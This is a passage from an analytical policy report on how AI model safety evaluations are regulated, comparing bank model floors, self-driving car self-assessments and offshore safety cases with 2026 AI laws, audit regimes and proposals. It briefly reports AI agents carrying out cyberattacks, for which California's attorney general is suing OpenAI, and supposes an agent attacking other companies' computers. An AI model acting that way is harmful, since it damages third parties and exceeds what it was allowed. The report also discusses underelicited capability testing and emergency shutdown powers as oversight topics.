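The Committee's 2013 *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book* compared how 32 large banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. These differences could move the most extreme banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were much closer to it. The Committee also compared banks'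 actual portfolios and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what the banks held.

A similar exercise on trading portfolios, which the Committee published in 2013, also found large differences. Some arose because supervisors had imposed different requirements on the banks they oversaw. Case-by-case approval can therefore be inconsistent even if every company is honest.

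### The 72.5% floor

In December 2017 the Committee agreed to limit how much banks could gain from using their own models. A bank would have to calculate its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard weights. It would then have to use the modelled total or 72.5% of the standard total, whichever was larger.

Suppose three banks hold the same loans, for which the standard total is €100 billion. Their models give totals of €50 billion, €65 billion and €80 billion, and the floor is €72.5 billion.

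| Modelled total | Minimum capital without the floor (8%) | Minimum capital with the floor (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| €50 billion | €4.0 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €65 billion | €5.2 billion | €5.8 billion |
| €80 billion | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion |

The gap between the highest and lowest requirement shrinks from €2.4 billion to €0.6 billion. When the loans differ, though, the floor makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold as much capital as one whose model is too optimistic, as long as both models produce requirements below the floor. It also reduces what the safer bank gains from making its loans safer or its model more accurate.

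At the same time, the Committee stopped banks from using their own models for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and computer failures. It also restricted their use of models for loans to large companies, which default too rarely to provide much data. It planned to phase in the full floor by 2027 but postponed this to 2028 because of the pandemic. Some countries have chosen later dates.

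An AI regulator could similarly let developers choose how to elicit a model's abilities but bar them from claiming that the model is less capable than a standard test has found. Developers could still report a higher result from their own methods. Unlike the bank rule, this rule would disregard any lower result they obtained, which seems right for a test that cannot overstate a model's abilities. If the standard test had faulty questions or leaked answers, developers would need some way to challenge it.

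### Self-driving cars and voluntary self-assessments

In the US, carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before they go on sale, but it can order a recall if it later finds a defect. The federal standards included very little about whether a computer could drive.

In September 2017 NHTSA published *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which encouraged companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. It suggested 12 topics, including the conditions in which the car could drive itself, how it detected and responded to other road users, what it did when something failed, and how the company had tested it. NHTSA did not judge what companies published, and companies could test and sell cars without waiting for a response.

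Waymo published the first assessment in October 2017. It described the sensors on Waymo's self-driving car and how the company tested its software in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. General Motors and others followed. Safety campaigners such as Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that many of these documents read like marketing brochures. A company could describe a large testing programme without saying how often the car had failed or what result would have made it delay a launch.

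In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber published its first self-assessment that November. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, found that Uber's software was not designed to consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. In 2019 it recommended that NHTSA require self-assessments from companies testing on public roads and evaluate whether their safeguards were adequate.

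In June 2021, NHTSA instead ordered companies to report certain crashes that involved automated driving. The reports gave outsiders some information about what had happened on the road, but they did not always include how far the cars had driven, which makes crash rates hard to compare.

Companies could also leave things out of the reports. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. California could stop the cars because state law required a permit, but the voluntary self-assessment did not involve a federal permit that NHTSA could withdraw.

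In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme, AV STEP, under which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases and safety management. Joining would be voluntary, but companies that joined would also have to share more data.

### What reviewers need

A description protects the public only if somebody competent reads it, can see the evidence behind it and can reject it. The Nimrod case shows that these conditions are not enough when reviewers assume they already know the answer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a similar problem in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where formal compliance hid safety problems that people preferred to overlook.

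The power to refuse also affects what companies do before anyone reviews their work. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe this effect in drug approval, where a company must run trials and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can sell the drug. The regulator probably wants stronger evidence than the company would, so the company does more testing. The company also wants to stay on good terms with the regulator because it will need approval for its next drug. HSE similarly thought that operators prepared more thoroughly because they knew it would examine their safety cases.

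This power weakens once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

Carpenter and Ezell set out why drug approval is workable and ask whether AI meets the same conditions, without arguing for or against an approval system for AI. Drug regulators know which molecule they are approving and which company is responsible for it. They can see that trials are taking place, and they know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage. With AI, another company can change a model after approval, developers can test in private, and some dangers may be ones nobody has imagined. But training the largest models takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it and a regulator might be able to detect it.

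Another problem is the shortage of reviewers. Brundage and colleagues counted a few hundred specialists at nonprofits and government institutes, who would be stretched if they had to read a full safety case for every major release. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, although AI would need far fewer reviewers because it has far fewer companies to supervise.

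The AI bodies differ most in what they can demand.

| Reviewer | Expertise | Power to refuse | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, for offshore platforms | Specialist inspectors | No operation without an accepted safety case | The safety case, plus inspections and audits |
| Bank supervisors | Specialist examiners | Can reject a bank's model | The bank's data and staff |
| NHTSA, for voluntary self-assessments | Engineers, but no duty to review | None over the assessment | Whatever the company published |
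| UK AI Security Institute | Technical staff who run their own tests | None | What developers agree to provide |
| European AI Office | Technical staff and outside experts | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it before release | Can demand documents and access to the model |

The European office comes closest to having all three. It differs from HSE mainly in timing, because a developer can release a model and argue about the evidence later, while the regulator had to decide before anyone could legally operate a platform. Withdrawing a model after release may also be too late if people can download and keep it.

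The UK institute's staff can test a model themselves, which gives them better evidence than a written safety case alone, but a developer can ignore their findings. The institute could advise a regulator that had the power to refuse approval, much as technical specialists advised HSE's decision-makers.

Developers also have internal reviewers, such as the OpenAI group that advised on the release of GPT-5.6. These advisers may have great expertise and excellent access, but the company makes the final decision about its own product. Occidental's senior managers were in a similar position before Piper Alpha, and Cullen found that they had been too easily satisfied that the platform was safe.

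Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers declare and justify their assumptions. This would require a regulator with all three advantages, and reviewers who reach similar conclusions from similar evidence. A regulator could test reviewers' consistency the way the Basel Committee tested banks, by giving several teams the same model and safety case and asking each whether it would approve the release. If the teams disagreed widely, a developer's chances of approval would depend on which team reviewed its case, and the regulator would have good reason to fix more of the requirements in advance.

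## What AI laws and current proposals require

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the EU had passed laws that affect how developers evaluate AI models. These laws mostly specify what developers must report and, increasingly, who may check their work. They leave most decisions about questions, prompts and thresholds to the developers. Several proposals would go further, and California's incoming governor has promised to act on one of them in January.

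### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

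The law lists the topics a company has to describe, such as the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model and how it uses outside assessors. The company decides for itself what the thresholds are and how much outside assessment to have.

A company must follow the description it publishes and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. If it promises to ask every new model 100 virology questions, it has to ask all 100, but it could instead promise ten easy questions and ask only those. SB 53 also gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because vague promises are harder to break. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

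SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, these reports cover intended uses, supported languages and third-party evaluations, and summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks. Because a summary is enough, a report could comply with SB 53 and still fail most of STREAM's 28 criteria.

SB 53 follows an approach called "trust but verify", which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out for the governor. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. A detailed rule written too early could entrench a policy that doesn't work, but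 waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for writing better rules later.

Singer and colleagues treat how much detail a framework should contain as a choice California still has to make. They know the subject well, though some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53.

Critics think SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general write more detailed rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators removed that power and instead asked the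 state's technology department to send the legislature recommendations. If the frameworks turn out to be too vague, California will probably need another law to fix them.

Singer and colleagues partly agree. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but say more should follow and that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have set a kind of minimum standard, though a very loose one, by barring developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the act closer to SB 53.

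Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes this requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and the California and New York laws.

How much an audit adds depends on the standard the auditor applies. Suppose a developer's framework promises a virology test before each major release and extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80%. An auditor who checks compliance with the framework can confirm that the test took place and that a model scoring 83% got the safeguards, but would have no grounds to object that the questions were too easy or that the testers tried only one prompt. Those objections require a standard written by someone other than the developer.

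### Registered auditors and designated verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws covering AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as two tiers, with a voluntary credential above a compulsory register.

AB 1405 creates the register. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without being on it. This is an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment would probably not count by itself, so METR and SecureBio may be able to do much of their usual work without registering.

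The law restricts who may do the audit. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not use anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, according to CalMatters. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

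According to Mondaq, AB 1405 also requires the audit report to include the audit's scope, results and limitations, remedies for any deficiencies, and a signed statement of compliance. The report must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so the company is again judged partly against its own rules.

The second law, SB 813, lets a state agency designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. Applicants must submit "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). California will therefore judge applicants partly on the procedures they describe, without prescribing any.

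The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Verifiers may take payment from those companies at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. They can lose their designation for reasons that include poor records, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. Each year they must send the agency and the legislature a summary of their standards and methods, and they may redact trade secrets if they explain why.

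SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier or have an audit, but it gives them a legal incentive to do so. If somebody sues over harm done by a model, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This clause refers to the audit having taken place and does not mention its findings, so courts will have to decide how much credit a company gets for an audit it failed.

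Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, sponsored the bill. In October 2025, after the bill had stalled, Fathom's Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would change the type of legal protection for participating companies. The clause that passed is far weaker than immunity.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets standards for outcomes, licensed organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. In Fathom's words, "the builder, tester, and standard-setter are three separate entities". SB 813 separates the builder from the tester but doesn't require the state to set safety outcomes for models. The agency must consult working groups on standards, and the verifiers propose their own metrics, so they may end up setting much of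 the standard.

An earlier draft of the bill, covered in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also allowed an audit to be an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final text leaves out that option. It also leaves out the separate state commission on AI standards and safety described in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and gives the work to an existing agency.

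The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, defends it as a "voluntary flexible framework". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, instead argued in the CBS News article *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". Her argument seems to call for compulsory audits, which neither law requires.

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and until 1 December 2027 to complete the register, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 required. In December 2026 California therefore had neither designated verifiers nor criteria for choosing them.

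### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU sets stricter requirements for the tests themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains what that involves. Developers don't have to follow the Code and can show in other ways that they comply with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused.

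The Code specifies part of what developers test. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other dangers themselves.

On method, Appendix 3 asks for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The laboratory troubleshooting test that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 shows what these mean:

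- Internal validity means that the score reflects what happened in the test and not a fault in it, such as a scorer that rejects correct answers.
- External validity means that the result holds outside the test, so a model that does badly on written protocols would also be of little use to somebody in a real laboratory.
- Reproducibility means that another team using the same materials and settings would get a similar result.

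Appendix 3 also calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art. This is probably the closest any rule in force comes to a minimum standard for method, but like the US rules for small aircraft, it sets only a goal. AI developers, however, have no list of accepted methods for meeting that goal, so whether their elicitation was state of the art is a matter of opinion.

One advantage of the phrase over a fixed method is that it doesn't go out of date. If evaluators find a better way to bring out a model's abilities, developers have to keep up even if no one rewrites the Code.

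The Code is more specific about outside evaluators. Developers should have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own testing, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. After release, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of the model, including versions with minimal safety constraints. They may not take legal action against evaluators for testing in good faith, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

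The developer also chooses the pass mark. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it has to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that none of its models has reached, and justify which levels it considers acceptable. It must leave a margin in case its testers underestimated the model. If a developer treats a score of 80% as dangerous and thinks weak elicitation could have lowered the model's score by 10 points, a score of 72% should already worry it. The Code does not specify how big the margin should be.

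Developers send the resulting model report to the European AI Office before release, but don't need its approval. The public may see only a summary.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model and order a recall. The AI Act also lets it evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. This power to evaluate is the EU's best safeguard against careless testing, because the Commission can have someone else repeat a test that produced a suspiciously low score.

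### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

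These terms cover how a company governs itself. They resemble the "who" part of a minimum standard because a company would have to admit an external auditor. But that auditor could check the company's paperwork thoroughly without ever asking whether a model can help make a weapon. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the accord's self-regulation with the laws that California was passing in the same weeks. Newsom accused Trump of allowing "the fox to guard the henhouse", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

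Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more specific promise, to host outside evaluators inside their companies. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Amodei's plan to give these teams "employee-like access" so that they can "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

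The promise specifies who does the checking and, roughly, what they can see. This access could be very valuable because an evaluator working in the company's offices can notice that a test was rushed or that a bad result never reached the report. But under the plan, evaluators check whether a company keeps its commitments, so a company with weak commitments would be easy to approve. The companies and evaluators also still have to agree on who controls what the evaluators publish.

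OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Competitors have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want a rival to see an unreleased model.

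### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body whose testing of frontier models would be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September. It would test models before release, so it could in principle set all five parts of an evaluation.

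Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as his model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, examines the brokers, and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves most of its rules.

A body like this could change its tests much faster than an international standards committee and could pay well enough to attract experts. However, FINRA can enforce its rules because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion can end a firm's business. An AI company that left a voluntary body would lose some goodwill but could keep releasing models. The largest developers would also have a lot of influence over the tests and could choose ones that suited their own models or that smaller rivals could not afford.

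### California's plan for state standards

California's proposal comes closest to a certified minimum standard. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. Under these, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

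UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations, not the state, would turn the state's standards into testing procedures, carry out continuing assessments and give regulators their unredacted findings. The proposal would supply the standard-setter that SB 813 lacks and make verification compulsory.

It would also leave the hardest part, deciding how to test for compliance, to the verifiers. If a standard required that a model give no meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known pathogen, one verifier might use a written test, and another might run a study in which novices work in a laboratory with the model's help. A developer that could choose its verifier would probably choose the one that used the written test.

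According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts suggest that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to verifiers, which would stop developers from shopping around for a verifier. They also want the state to be able to revoke the licence of a verifier that loses its independence or expertise. METR's Rif Saurous had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

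A less convincing proposal would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge would give companies a reason to buy fewer audits, though this would matter little if the state decided how much auditing each company must have.

The plan would also cut the time companies have to report critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and it would revive the "kill switch", a required shutdown capability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics of the 2024 bill that preceded SB 53 called this requirement technically infeasible, and legislators left it out of SB 53. Opinion has shifted since the summer's break-ins, and the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

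None of this was law at the start of December. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, strongly favours the plan. He notes that the legislature was due back on 7 December, that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had pledged to follow through after taking office in January. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger danger to the plan than Congress.

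The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached similar conclusions on the same day. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in UK regulation, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published as a discussion draft in June. Developers with revenue above $500 million would publish frameworks and have an independent audit every six months, according to Your AI Reference (2026). In exchange, Congress would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, though states could still regulate how people use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the proposal with the state laws.

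Audits every six months would be a big advance on SB 53, but the freeze could stop states from trying anything stricter. Public Citizen, a consumer group, objected that the federal government would do most of the oversight despite having "repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised the proposal and wanted a national standard.

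Neither this draft nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by December. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, but a bill needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Trump opposes binding rules, so a strong federal standard before 2029 looks unlikely unless he changes his mind or the rules are attached to a bill he has to sign.

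### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | What is tested | How | Who tests or audits | What passes | What is reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risks | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Set topics, published |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much as SB 53 | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Much as SB 53 |
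| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Much as SB 53 | Mostly left open | Independent auditor, every year | Mostly left open | Much as SB 53 |
| California AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from 2029 | Controls needed to comply with state law | Auditor decides | Registered, independent auditor | The state law in question | Set contents, sent to the company |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due by May 2027 | Verifier proposes | Verifier proposes | Designated verifier, if the company wants one | Nothing set | Verifier's yearly summary of methods |
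| EU Code of Practice | Enforcement since August 2026 | Four named dangers and any others found | General goals, such as validity | Developer and, usually, outsiders | Developer sets and justifies | Full report to the AI Office |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Left open | Left open | External auditor | Left open | Left open |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised, terms in dispute | The company's practices and commitments | Mostly the evaluator | Outsiders with employee-like access | The company's own commitments | In dispute |
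| Industry standards body | Under discussion | Body would decide | Body would decide | The body | Undecided | Undecided |
| California's November plan | Recommendation | State standards | Licensed verifiers write the tests | Licensed verifier, perhaps assigned by the state | State baseline | Unredacted findings to the state |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Developer's framework | Mostly left open | Independent auditor, every six months | Mostly left open | Published framework |
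| FRONTIER Act | House proposal | Model safety | Mostly left open | Embedded outside evaluators | Mostly left open | Mostly left open |

### Whether a failed assessment can stop a release

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supports outside assessment but worries that governments will do it badly. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poor system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring audits as an example of too narrow a scope. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, the group adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to.

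CDT's Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, including measurement standards and a duty to fix the problems testers find. Without these, she expects testing to be a "checkbox exercise". Fathom argues that companies will seek verification because it brings trust and legal clarity. This may work for a firm selling software to hospitals, which can insist on a certificate. The argument is less persuasive for a developer racing to release the most capable model, since that developer may gain more from being first than from being verified.

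Rubio-Licht argues that a company whose model fails a safety evaluation should have to fix it or withhold it. Very little current law requires this. Under SB 53, a bad result stops a release only if the developer's own framework requires it. A developer that follows the EU's Code may not proceed if it considers a risk unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself, and the Commission can usually intervene only later. SB 813 gives verifiers no power over releases.

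The companies' promises about embedded evaluators don't settle the question either. In Amodei's plan, the evaluators check whether a company keeps its commitments, so their findings would matter most where the company had already promised to hold back a model with a certain result. The law OpenAI supports would require developers to let evaluators in, but this wouldn't by itself require them to act on the findings.

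California's plan would let officials shut a model down, but only on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure needed to address the threat. This power suits a case where an agent is already attacking other companies' computers, but a worrying score on a virology test a week before release might not be enough. For the state to stop a release on that basis, its baseline would have to set a maximum score or name someone to decide whether a score is too high.

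## Which parts to fix and which to describe

Lawmakers have mostly fixed who checks a model and what the developer reports, and have left the test itself to the people running it. Lawyers and economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, usually outside AI, and their work helps explain when it makes sense to set a requirement in advance.

### What a rule costs

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways of writing a law. Lawmakers can write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which settles beforehand what the law requires. Or they can write a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, and let a court decide afterwards whether a particular driver broke it.

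Kaplow's terms are confusing here, because the "minimum standards" that people propose for AI evaluations are what he calls rules, such as a requirement to give a model at least 50 attempts at each task. The EU Code's call for state-of-the-art elicitation is a standard in his sense, since nobody knows exactly what it requires until an official looks at a particular test. A described procedure works like one of his standards only if somebody judges the description and can act on that judgement.

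Rules typically take more work to create, because somebody has to decide the answer before any case comes up. They are then easier to use, both for people deciding how to act and for officials judging what those people did.

Suppose writing a rule for one part of an evaluation takes 100 units of work, checking each evaluation against it takes 2, and judging an evaluation afresh takes 10. After n evaluations, the rule has taken 100 + 2n units and fresh judgement would have taken 10n. The rule saves work only if n is above 12.5, so it has to stay in use for at least 13 evaluations.

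Traffic police apply a speed limit millions of times, but a rule for evaluating frontier AI gets far fewer uses because only a few companies develop it. If six companies each release three models a year, a rule gets 18 uses a year. A rule that prescribes a particular biology test and goes out of date after six months gets nine uses, at a total cost of 118, compared with 90 for judging each case afresh. A rule about the contents of the report might last five years and get 90 uses, at a total cost of 280, compared with 900 for judging each case afresh.

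These calculations leave out mistakes. If a wrong decision about a model causes a loss of C, and the share of decisions that are wrong is r under the rule and j under reviewers, the rule saves 8 − C(r − j) per evaluation. It produces a net saving once n exceeds 100 / [8 − C(r − j)], and never does if the saving per evaluation is zero or negative.

Suppose C is 50 and reviewers are wrong 10% of the time. A new rule that is wrong 5% of the time saves 10.5 per evaluation and recovers what was spent on writing it by the tenth evaluation. If models then change so much that the rule is wrong 30% of the time, each use loses 2, and the regulator should drop the rule however much it cost to write.

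For catastrophic dangers, a mistake would cost far more than 50. If C is 1,000, the saving of 8 is worth less than one percentage point of accuracy. Paperwork costs then hardly matter, so the regulator should fix a part of the test only if a rule would get it right at least as often as a reviewer. That is plausible for a rule against tuning a model's set-up on the final test questions, but much less so for a rule about which prompts to try.

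Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is. A developer preparing a release can follow a rule that requires 50 attempts without difficulty. If the law requires "adequate" testing, the developer has to guess what a reviewer will accept months later.

He also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. A rule can require 50 attempts for every test, or it can set different numbers for a dozen kinds of test. A regulator who finds a simple rule too crude can therefore try a more detailed one before giving up on rules, though it will take more work to write and probably need revising sooner.

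### Method, results or planning

Kaplow's model doesn't cover what a regulator should write rules about. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three things a regulator can control: the technology or method a firm uses, the results it achieves, and how it plans. The best choice depends on how easily the regulator can measure results and on how much firms differ from one another and change over time.

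| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Regulate the method or the results | Regulate the results |
| Results are costly to measure | Regulate the method | Regulate the firm's planning |

American meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which are poor ways to detect bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards. Each plant draws a flow chart of its process, finds the points where it can control a hazard, and sets a limit at each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It must then monitor those points, correct failures and keep records. Inspectors don't approve the plan beforehand, but they can examine the records, take samples and find the plant in violation.

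Massachusetts used a weaker version for toxic chemicals. Firms had to write plans for using less of these chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify the plans, but they did not have to carry out the plans, and the public could not read them. California's SB 53 is stricter because it requires AI developers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

Frontier AI as a whole belongs in the bottom right of the table. Nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether a safety evaluation was accurate, and developers' models and methods change every few months. Coglianese and Lazer think the case for regulating a firm's planning is strong in these conditions, partly because firms usually know better than the government how to reduce the harm they cause. But firms may lack a motive to use that knowledge, so the regulator has to find a way to give them one. In *Management-Based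 Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash conclude that the gains from such strategies are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

Different parts of a single evaluation need different kinds of rules, though. Every developer can keep logs in much the same way from year to year, so a regulator can prescribe the method. Developers may use very different software to mark answers, but a regulator can cheaply measure how accurate the marking is by having experts mark a sample and comparing the two sets of marks. Elicitation is harder to regulate, since the right method varies from model to model and nobody can easily tell how much ability the testers missed.

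Supporters of licensed verifiers would rather regulate results throughout. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarises a workshop that Fathom held on the idea in Paris in February 2026. Panellists noted that evaluators typically try a handful of prompts, while some failures emerge only over conversations with hundreds of turns. This is a serious problem for a system based on outcomes, because verifiers can only hold companies to outcomes they can measure.

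Fathom expects competition between verifiers to improve the measurements. Competition might do so if customers or insurers choose the verifier and want accurate results. But a developer in a hurry would probably prefer the verifier with the quickest test.

### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) asks similar questions about nine safety practices for frontier AI. It argues that policymakers should write specific rules only where people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. Specific rules also make more sense where companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, because such companies will interpret a vague principle in their own favour.

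A July 2024 paper concludes that requirements for model evaluations should be "rather abstract for now". It describes evaluation at the time as more art than science, with no best practices yet. It also argues that a developer's own staff know which elicitation techniques work on its models, so a government would struggle to specify good ones. A law might require evaluations, name the kinds of ability to test for and involve independent third parties, without prescribing a test.

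Reporting requirements, by contrast, should be "quite specific", because governments already know roughly what information they need, model cards are common, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, closely overseeing how developers apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. They list their assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Anyone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably want more rules from the start.

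For elicitation, their questions support both a principle, because nobody knows the best method, and a rule, because a developer can make its model look safer by testing it lazily. They rely on close oversight to deal with this, which requires expert reviewers, who are in short supply.

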